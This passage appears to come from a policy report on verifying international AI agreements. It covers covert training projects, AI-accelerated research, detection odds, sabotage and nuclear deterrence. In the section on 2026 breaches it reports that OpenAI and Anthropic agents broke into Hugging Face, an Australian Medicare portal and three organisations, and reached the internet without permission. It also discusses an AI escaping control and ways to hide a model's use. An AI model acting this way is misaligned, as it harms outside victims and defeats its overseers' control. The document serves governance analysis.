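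They also suggest a less reassuring explanation, which is that companies may have found methods that suit large runs because their computing power was growing, so they had little reason to look for others. A developer that could never get more chips, such as a covert programme, would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If it succeeded, it would escape the bottleneck, and a compute threshold would limit it less than its rivals realised.

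An experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, shows how quickly AI can run out of easy improvements. In July 2026 it reported on AI agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so later models or a different set-up might do better.

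AI may also be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose half the compute goes to a process that AI cannot improve. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for the other half, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". A hidden project could gain a lead from a spurt without starting an intelligence explosion, but the lead would stop growing when the easy improvements ran out.

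### Is the loop getting stronger?

METR tracks AI models' "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. IFP says this horizon doubles roughly every seven months, which is close to the average since 2019, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon grows about threefold a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its current tasks are too short to show whether the newest models have kept up this pace.

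A strengthening loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would extra chips and staff. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year. A covert programme would have to do without most of that growth.

The companies' own records show AI doing more of their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at choosing a project's next step. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64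 per cent of the time in April 2026.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. By September, its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper.

These companies sell the models they are praising, and their figures mostly measure how much work AI does, which doesn't show that AI is improving any faster as a result. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and still advance at the old pace if that quarter was the easiest work or if its progress was limited by chips.

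Direct evidence of acceleration is much weaker. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August 2026, though Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a higher trend. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

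*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a self-improvement loop can pass the threshold at which it amplifies itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress can also continue for years below that threshold, as long as companies keep adding chips and people. A government therefore could not rely on benchmarks to show when the threshold had been crossed.

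Forecasters disagree about how soon the acceleration might come. In a METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. An agreement signed now would probably still be in force then, so negotiators would take a considerable risk by assuming a weak feedback loop.

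### What secrecy would do to the loop

All these estimates describe companies in a large and fairly open industry. Burtsev's model helps explain what a secret project would lose. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which is the number of further improvements of the same size that one improvement in AI leads to through faster research. The gains multiply if this number is above one and die out if it is below one.

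Laboratories that share improvements can have a combined reproduction number above one even if each is below one alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from improvements that the other shares. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress in the pair amplifies itself. A covert project might read the open laboratories' papers without sharing anything in return. It would benefit from their progress, but its own number would still be 0.7. If a pause then stopped the open laboratories, the project would have only its own work to build on, and its progress would slow. If its own number were above one, its progress would keep amplifying itself during the pause.

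The time needed for each turn of the loop also limits how fast a lead can grow. A developer has to train a new model before using it for research, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In Burtsev's model, even with unlimited research effort, a project with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle would need at least ten months to double a small advantage. A three-month cycle would cut that to about five months. Ord (2026) finds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time for each turn shrinks rapidly towards zero, though progress could still be faster than exponential without running away.

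Chan and colleagues mention that a covert project might shorten the cycle by improving an existing model after its main training run, but they say nobody knows how far such improvements could go.

Secrecy would also restrict a hidden programme's access to money and equipment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic loop alongside the technical one: better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. In one of the paper's simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. A hidden programme cannot sell its model openly, and even a well-funded government would have to hide any extra chips it bought, so the programme's lead would depend almost entirely on better software.

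### How long companies keep a lead

In open competition, rivals usually catch up within months. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI analysis that put open models, whose developers publish the weights, four months behind the best closed ones. Models that take first place on Epoch's capabilities index have held it for a median of seven weeks.

The seven-week figure measures how often first place changes hands, not how long a rival needs to close a large gap. If two companies took turns every few weeks releasing a model one point better than the other's, first place would change hands each time even though neither company was ever far ahead. Release dates can also hide part of a lead. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matched it four months after the release would be seven months behind.

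These figures are a poor guide to a secret programme. Commercial rivals hire each other's staff, read the same papers and buy similar chips. A hidden programme would share far less unless someone leaked or stole its work, so its lead could last much longer than four months.

But the same secrecy would make the lead harder to build, because the programme would have fewer chips and researchers. A hidden lead would probably grow and fade more slowly than a commercial one. If the rivals had stopped developing AI, the lead might not fade at all.

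### Two years beside moving or frozen rivals

Suppose a hidden project has 0.5 per cent of the compute used for AI research, as in the Plan A scenario, and runs for two years before anyone finds it. It starts with the same models and methods as its rivals but learns nothing from them afterwards. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so that a hundred times as many chips make research ten times as fast, the project starts at about 7 per cent (√0.005) of its rivals' combined pace.

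The table measures progress in months at the rivals' pace before the agreement. In the middle column, a pause has stopped the rivals completely. In the right-hand column, they continue at their earlier pace in monitored data centres. Each row uses a different assumption about how quickly the hidden project's AI speeds up its own research.

| How often the hidden project's pace doubles | Lead after two years if rivals are frozen | Position after two years if rivals keep advancing |
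|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.7 months ahead | 22 months behind |
| Every 12 months | 3.7 months ahead | 20 months behind |
| Every 6 months | 9 months ahead | 15 months behind |
| Every 4 months | 26 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| Every 3 months | 78 months ahead | 54 months ahead |

The hidden project overtakes advancing rivals only if its pace doubles about every four months for two years, on chips it cannot easily add to. Even this comparison favors the cheat, because the rivals in the table get no help from the loop. If the same loop worked for everyone, the rivals would remain about 14 times as fast as the hidden project in every row.

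If its rivals make no progress, the project is ahead in every row of the table, which is the standing-still objection again. The hidden 0.5 per cent would also be a tiny share of the research compute in use before a pause, but might be nearly all of it afterwards.

The results are sensitive to the square-root assumption. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, a project whose pace never doubled would be about four days ahead of frozen rivals after two years. If chips mattered less, and the pace rose with compute to the power of 0.3, the lead would be about five months. How much a small hidden project could achieve is therefore uncertain, because it is uncertain whether experiments are a bottleneck.

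If the cheat could read its rivals' papers, its position in the right-hand column would improve. It could then match their methods and add its own, which would be worth 1.7 months of progress if its pace never doubled. But it would still have only one two-hundredth of their chips for training. If methods became three times as efficient each year, making up for this 200-fold shortage of compute would take about 4.8 years of improvements. Against a single rival with a tenth of the world's research compute, the shortage would be 20-fold and would take about 2.7 years to make up. The cheat could instead use its secret methods in its declared data centres, where it had plenty of chips, but inspectors might then notice the methods.

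Many possible agreements would slow the race without stopping it. If an agreement slowed the rivals to 30 per cent of their earlier pace, a hidden project would have to double its pace about every seven months to overtake them within two years, compared with every four months if they had not slowed down. Negotiators could also try to keep useful discoveries from reaching a hidden project. Under Plan A, the open projects would advance more by adding chips than by finding better methods, partly because methods can leak and a small covert project couldn't get the chips.

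Rivals would also find it harder to catch up after a pause if the loop were strong. If the hidden project's pace doubled every six months, then after two years it would be slightly faster than the combined pace of all its rivals before the pause. Rivals who resumed at their old pace would never catch up. They would have to use the loop to speed up their own progress, with many more chips. If the project's pace doubled only once a year, it would reach about 28 per cent of the rivals' old combined pace after two years. If it then stopped accelerating, rivals who resumed at their old pace could close the gap in about five months.

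A government that mainly fears losing control of AI will care less about a hidden project's lead over rivals than about how far the project gets. If the rivals keep advancing, the most capable AI, and probably the most dangerous, will usually be in data centres that inspectors can see. Under a pause, the hidden project might be the only one building AI more dangerous than any that already exists. It would advance more slowly than an open project would have, but nobody outside could check its precautions.

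The example also suggests how soon monitors would have to act under a pause. Suppose the compliant countries could tolerate a three-month lead. If the hidden project's pace stayed constant, monitors would have about 42 months to find the project. If the pace doubled every six months, they would have 15 months, and if it doubled every three months, they would have 10. Even rapid doubling would leave some time, because the project starts with so few chips. But with a doubling every three months, half of the 78-month lead would appear in the last three months of the two years.

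## Learning of a hidden model from its use

If monitors miss a hidden training run, they may still discover the model later, because its owner has to use it to benefit from it. Whether they discover it in time depends largely on how it is used. Building an army of robots would take time and leave plenty of evidence, but breaking into a rival's computers might be quick and leave little.

### From a trained model to an advantage

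The owner first needs chips to run the model. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model with 900 billion internal numbers, a plausible size for a run that large. Producing one token, or about three-quarters of a word, takes roughly two operations per internal number, so an H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed would produce about 55 tokens a second. If each copy of the model produces 50 tokens a second without a break, the 24,000 chips that trained the model could run about 27,000 copies.

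The owner needs no new buildings to run the model, because the hidden site that trained it can switch to running it when training ends. Satellite images would show little change. A thousand copies would need only about 900 chips and 1.3 megawatts, which the owner might hide among the permitted work of a declared data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can track the broad pattern of each other's spending on chips and power without cooperation, but cannot reliably learn the details of what another state computes.

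Other uses need more equipment, and some would be much easier to notice.

| What the owner does with the model | What it needs | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs many copies | Chips and power, perhaps at the original site | Very little, unless it builds a new site |
| Speeds up its own AI research | Chips for experiments | Researchers who stop publishing, or declared models that improve for no clear reason |
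| Breaks into computers | A few copies and an internet connection | Intrusions of unusual speed, scale or skill |
| Plans, negotiates and persuades | A few copies and good information | Successes that also have ordinary explanations |
| Designs weapons | Laboratories, prototypes and test ranges | Sudden technical results, flight tests and explosions |
| Builds up its industry and armed forces | Factories, materials, robots and trained units | Construction, orders for parts and military exercises |

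### What factories and weapons tests would reveal

The optimistic argument is that only the last two rows could overturn the balance between major powers, and that both take time. Even if AI designed a missile in a week, the AI's owner would still have to test the missile, and foreign governments already watch for such tests. They could start work on a defence without proving that a hidden model had designed the missile.

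An industrial build-up would give a longer warning. Suppose the owner needs a million robots to gain a military advantage, and foreign intelligence agencies would notice the build-up at 30,000. Growing from 30,000 to a million takes about five doublings, so other countries would have about five years to respond if the number of robots doubles every year, or about 15 months if it doubles every three months.

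This warning could disappear if an agreement left automated factories in place, because the owner could build robots openly and later put the hidden model in charge of them. Other countries would have watched the build-up for years and thought it legal. The owner could also use the model to improve the software in drones it already had. Inspectors would probably miss that change. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited degree, even after five years of serious effort.

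### Advantages that leave little to see

Pessimists point to cyber operations, persuasion and planning, which need little equipment. IFP warns that a company whose internal models pulled far ahead of public ones could gain significant advantages in cyber operations and social persuasion, though IFP calls such risks speculative. A government with a hidden model might gain the same advantages over other governments. For example, it could read a rival's diplomatic messages before a negotiation, and the rival might conclude that it had just faced good negotiators.

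A careful owner would also supply false explanations. It could credit a breakthrough to a well-known scientist, or a successful intrusion to a human spy. It might release a fairly good model openly so that outsiders had an innocent explanation for the hidden model's results.

An owner who wants to keep a model secret has to pass up many opportunities to use it, which limits what the model is worth. If each use has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the model, the chance of exposure is 18 per cent after ten uses and 87 per cent after 100.

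That limit would not apply if the owner needed to use the model only once. The owner could keep the model idle until it was ready to disable a rival's nuclear command system, and the rival's first evidence of the model would be the attack. This would be very risky, for the reasons Fearon gives.

### How Britain concealed its use of Enigma

Britain faced the same choice in the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, read many German military messages enciphered on Enigma machines. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. If Germany had realised this, it could have changed its machines or procedures and made the messages unreadable.

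Few people were therefore allowed to know about Ultra, and commanders were supposed to act on it only when the enemy could explain the result in some other way. In the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft to fly over an Axis supply convoy they already knew about from decrypts. The convoy's crews saw the aircraft and blamed it when the attack came.

In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypted Enigma messages to hunt German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because sinking every ship might look suspicious. British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them as well. The German navy investigated the losses and concluded that Enigma was still secure.

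Even so, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, kept worrying about security. In February 1942 the navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a more complex Enigma machine, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for about ten months. This precaution took away much of Britain's advantage, even though Germany only suspected that someone was reading its messages.

German codebreakers were meanwhile reading an Allied cipher used for convoys. The Allies had been losing ships for a long time, but they could not tell why from the losses alone. They obtained firm proof that the cipher was broken in 1943, partly by decrypting German Enigma messages, and replaced it that June. Spies inside a hidden AI programme might likewise be more useful than any amount of analysis of its effects.

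Ultra helped Britain greatly, but it did not make victory quick or certain, and it needed Allied ships, aircraft and armies to have any effect. It revealed the German plan to invade Crete in May 1941, but Germany still captured the island. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who led the official history of British intelligence, thought Ultra shortened the war by at least two years.

Unlike Ultra, a hidden AI model would still work after its discovery. Germany could have ended much of Britain's advantage from Ultra by changing its ciphers. The owner of a hidden model would hide it mainly to avoid other countries' response, and could stop once it no longer feared that response.

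### How long the 2026 breaches went unnoticed

Several AI models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, which gives some evidence of how quickly anyone notices such activity. The models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were testing or using them outside any state programme and did not intend the break-ins.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates for the breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on the Medicare health insurance programme. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) covers the third case.

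| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | Three organisations breached by Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Main attack began 8 July and peaked 11–13 July | 19 June | Earliest in April |
| Developer identified it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Victim learned of it | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | OpenAI emailed on 10 September, and staff saw the email on 11 September | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
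| Public learned of it | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| Time from breach to developer's discovery | 12 days | Up to 54 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly but could not tell who was responsible. Its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model had powered it. According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

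For five days, the public knew that an AI had attacked a major company but not whose AI it was. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he wrote "would be an international crisis". During those five days, governments that suspected each other of hiding models might easily have blamed the wrong country.

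OpenAI had also overlooked earlier evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff investigated the alert but let the test continue. If a company can misread its own records, foreign inspectors with much less access could too.

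In the other two cases, the developers found the breaches by searching their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it had reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of what it described as billions of runs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

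A government with a hidden model would not search its records and notify its victims, and it would train its operators to avoid notice. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than they would be for similar intrusions by a state programme.

Larger attacks may be easier to notice, however, which is a reason for optimism. The Medicare breach was small, and Australian officials rated its impact as low. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger, with the agents running their own code on 41 of the company's main servers, and the company caught it within about a week. A cyber campaign large enough to change the balance of power would have to affect many more systems, giving defenders many more chances to notice it. But three cases are very few, and nobody knows how many breaches remain undiscovered.

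Governments can lose time even after someone tells them about a breach. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency that runs Medicare went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email. By then, 92 days had passed since the breach. In the fastest case in the previous section, a hidden project would double its pace of research in about that time.

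A hidden programme might also expose itself by accident. In all three cases, AI agents broke into systems that their developers had not meant them to touch, and a secret laboratory's agents could do the same. The laboratory could reduce the risk by cutting its computers off from the internet, but then it could not use the model for cyber operations from those computers.

### What a second chance adds to the standard

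Let d1 be the chance that monitors catch a hidden training run in time, and d2 the chance that they catch the model's use in time if they missed the training. The total chance of catching the violation is

1 − (1 − d1)(1 − d2).

If monitors detect 80 per cent of training runs (d1) and later detect half of those they missed (d2), they detect 90 per cent in total.

Even a d2 of 50 per cent is hard to achieve. Someone has to notice the activity, trace it to the right country's hidden model, and do both in time to act. If each of these steps has an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, d2 is 0.8^3, or about 51 per cent.

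The time available makes a large difference. The table assumes that d1 is 80 per cent and that, once the owner starts using the model, other countries have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month. The times are illustrative and exclude the time needed to respond.

| Use of the model | Time in which discovery would still help | d2 | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and military build-up | 24 months | 92% | 98% |
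| New weapon | 12 months | 72% | 94% |
| Cyber campaign | 1 month | 10% | 82% |

The real gap is probably wider, because factories are easier to spot than intrusions. Daley's remark that late detection provides information instead of a warning is therefore too pessimistic about a model whose owner still has to build factories, though it holds for one that can do its damage within weeks of training.

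The simple formula can also overstate protection, because an owner who is good at hiding training is probably also good at hiding use. Suppose half of all violators are careless, with a d1 of 96 per cent and a d2 of 80 per cent, and half are careful, with a d1 of 64 per cent and a d2 of 20 per cent. The averages are still 80 and 50 per cent, but monitors would catch 99 per cent of the careless violators and only 71 per cent of the careful ones, so the total chance of detection falls from 90 to about 85 per cent.

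A second chance helps most when the standard is modest. A government that wants 80 per cent protection could accept a d1 of 60 per cent if d2 were 50 per cent, and might be able to give up some of the most intrusive inspections. With the same d2, a government that wants 99 per cent protection would still need a d1 of 98 per cent, which is hardly easier to achieve than 99.

Governments can raise d2 without a rival's permission. Hugging Face's attackers spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. IFP recommends laws on reporting AI incidents and better American intelligence on foreign AI development. These measures would be useful even if nobody cheated, because they would help against criminals and accidents.

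They would help a government less if it mainly fears the AI itself, because running a dangerous model may be enough to cause the disaster. A fairly weak AI might reveal itself through a clumsy break-in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But if a more capable AI could escape control soon after being switched on, d2 would be close to zero, and total protection would be little better than the chance of catching the training run.

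## What a state could still do after detecting a violation

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" Governments discussing a nuclear test ban were arguing about how to detect secret tests, and he thought they were neglecting what would happen after one was detected. A government would not fear detection, he wrote, if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

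In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) considered four possible consequences for a violator: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Roberts (2001) writes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé thought sanctions would restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones.

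Restoring the earlier situation would not deter much either. If the worst a cheating state can expect is to end up where it would have been without a treaty, it may as well try. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted the injured country to go further, which meant paying for more weapons and risking a faster arms race.

Superpower arms treaties were less exposed to this problem because each side had an assured second strike, which was ready before any violation and did not depend on allies, sanctions or the violator's cooperation. The victim of a hidden AI project would have partial substitutes for a second strike. It could restart its own development, sabotage the project, disable the violator's data centres by a means both sides had accepted beforehand, or rely on its nuclear weapons.

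### Restarting development

Under Daley's agreement, the victim has never stopped developing AI. Under a halt like MIRI's, it would have to reconnect stored chips, update their software and bring its researchers back before it could train anything new, which is restoration in Iklé's terms.

Suppose that when the others discover the violation, the cheating country is ahead by three months of progress at the pre-halt pace. The table is based on the assumption that the compliant country returns to that pace as soon as it restarts.

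| Time needed to restart | Time from discovery to catching up, if the cheat advances at half that pace | Lasting gap if the cheat advances at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 9 months |

The last column may be the more realistic one. Once other countries have exposed the project, the state running it no longer needs to keep it small to hide it. It can leave the agreement and use its secret methods on all the chips it had declared. It would then still be ahead after being caught, whereas the violator Iklé described was only no worse off.

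To close the gap, the compliant country would need better methods or more chips than the violator. The United States could probably outpace a Chinese project, since Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI computing power, but China would have much more trouble catching an American one. So an agreement might need stricter monitoring of the country with more chips.

Stealing a model would be quicker than restarting development. Wildeford and Delaney thought in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A stolen model could close the gap in methods immediately, though the thief would still need chips to run it. Neither theft nor a restart helps a government that mainly fears the AI itself.

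### Sabotage and attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to stop a rival's AI project before it finishes. The responses they describe start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think rivals would deter each other even without a treaty, because any government seeking an AI monopoly would have to expect such attacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

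The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM leaves less time to act. A submarine can retaliate days after an attack, whereas sabotage works best before training ends, because once the owner has copied the finished model elsewhere, destroying the data centre removes only the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is pre-emption and say critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation.

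Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, argues that their plan is circular because it relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. AI research also advances in small steps, and each step may seem too small to justify an attack.

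Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large number of AIs doing AI research without people would be a clear enough line. They expect such a project to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to disrupt it. They add that a threat can deter rivals without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

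An agreement would answer part of the criticism by defining what counts as a violation. Under Daley's agreement, an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP is a violation whatever the model can do. Abecassis also favours lines that would be crossed earlier and more visibly, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. But the victim would still have to find the target, and a defector might prove that a hidden project exists without knowing where all its chips are.

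The damage might not last, either. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If an attacker destroyed 11 per cent of the chips at the start of a four-month training run, the rest could finish it in about four and a half months. If the attacker corrupted the model instead, the developer could go back to a saved copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, which slows the projects but doesn't stop them.

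Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think this underestimates how vulnerable the projects are. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The damage also wouldn't need to be permanent, because MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

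Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so, as in Iklé's "tails we're even", the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a violator would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions.

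Escalation is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before attacking an American data centre with software, let alone missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

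Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, since no major power would do nothing while a rival sought total dominance. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives them some support. In the single-round version of its game model, the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. But even if sabotage is likely without an agreement, it may not be a safe way to enforce one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and the attacks on Iran ended most of the inspections there.

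### Measures agreed in advance

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a system of threats is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's activities and enough ability to sabotage them, and governments could increase both. Plan A would do this partly by siting new data centres where the rival could disable them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests joint off-switches and building data centres in remote places to put fewer civilians at risk.

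These arrangements would not stop a hidden project, because a secret site would have no off-switch and would not be where the rival wanted it. But they would address the problem in the restart table, because the rival could disable the declared data centres as soon as the cheat tried to use them for its secret methods. Exposure would then leave the cheat with only its hidden chips, a tiny stock in Plan A's scenario. Losing access to the legal chips would go well beyond restoring the earlier situation, as Iklé wanted penalties to do.

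A government also needs less proof for a reversible response than for an irreversible one. Let p be the probability that the accused country is guilty, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the harm of acting if it is innocent. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(B + C). If a mistaken missile strike would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good, a government should be more than 90 per cent sure before it attacks. The threshold falls to 10 per cent for a shutdown if the harm of a mistaken one is only a ninth of the benefit of a correct one.

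Governments might use the switch too readily, though. Data centres also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, and a country might disable its rival's data centres at the start of a war. The accused country would probably disable the accuser's in return, so both would lose computing power, and the one that relied on it more would suffer more. Daley proposes starting with enhanced inspections or suspending reciprocal market access, which carry less of this risk.

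Some strategists want to make AI systems harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Its recommendations are inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

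The two approaches conflict over data centres, because the defences that protect a compliant country's computers would also protect a cheat's. They conflict much less over power grids, military communications and nuclear forces, since a country can protect all of these and still leave its largest AI data centres open to a shutdown.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive advanced AI

Nuclear weapons can limit how much a state gains by cheating, but they would not undo the violation, and no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over one undeclared training run. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss how fear of nuclear retaliation has made it difficult for states to impose their wishes fully on nuclear-armed rivals. If that remains true, as Fearon expects, a lead in AI is unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear power.

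Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, but Wildeford and Delaney think countries could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a credible ability to retaliate. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find submarines and mobile missiles, disable the systems that send launch orders, or shoot down whatever the victim launched.

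The personal blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could lead to ways of locating submarines and mobile launchers. Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and absorbs light within a few hundred metres at most, so navies search mainly by sound, and the best submarines make very little. AI could pick out a faint signal from background noise, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it.

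A sighting also loses its value quickly. A submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres after a day, roughly the area of England and Wales. An attacker would therefore have to follow every submarine continuously. If the victim had eight at sea and the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, at least one would survive 57 per cent of the time, possibly with dozens of warheads. The attacker would need a 99.4 per cent chance against each submarine to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. But a new kind of sensor that worked against one submarine might work against them all, so their chances of survival would not really be independent.

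Mobile missiles on land are easier to see, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes half an hour to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Covering that area would take about 45 warheads if each could destroy any launcher within three kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce that number. An attacker that could track the launcher continuously and redirect a missile in flight might need only one warhead.

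The defender could respond by digging tunnels, using decoys or jamming the satellites. AI might help with these as well. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) list hiding versus finding, and cyber offence versus cyber defence, among four military contests that AI could reshape.

Attacking command systems would be the fastest way to disarm a nuclear power, because it might need no new sensors or missiles. The AI models that broke into company and government computers in 2026 reached them over networks, but nuclear command systems are mostly separate from the public internet, so an attacker would probably need an insider, a compromised component or a radio link. The attacker would also have to defeat the backups. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander in case an attack destroys the government. Russian officers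 have described a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if the country's leaders were dead.

Those backups could strengthen deterrence but also make an accidental war more likely, because a government that feared losing contact with its forces might give more officers authority to launch. An attacker, meanwhile, could not test its software on the real system without risking discovery.

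An attacker's missile defence would have to be almost perfect to prevent retaliation. In the New START example, a surprise attack left the victim with 465 warheads. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would let through about 47, and one that stopped 99 per cent would let through about five. It would have to stop 99.8 per cent for the average number getting through to fall below one. AI could help to sort real warheads from decoys, but above the atmosphere there is no air resistance, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and better software cannot tell them apart if the sensors record no other difference. The attacker would also have to build and deploy the interceptors, which would take years and alert its rival.

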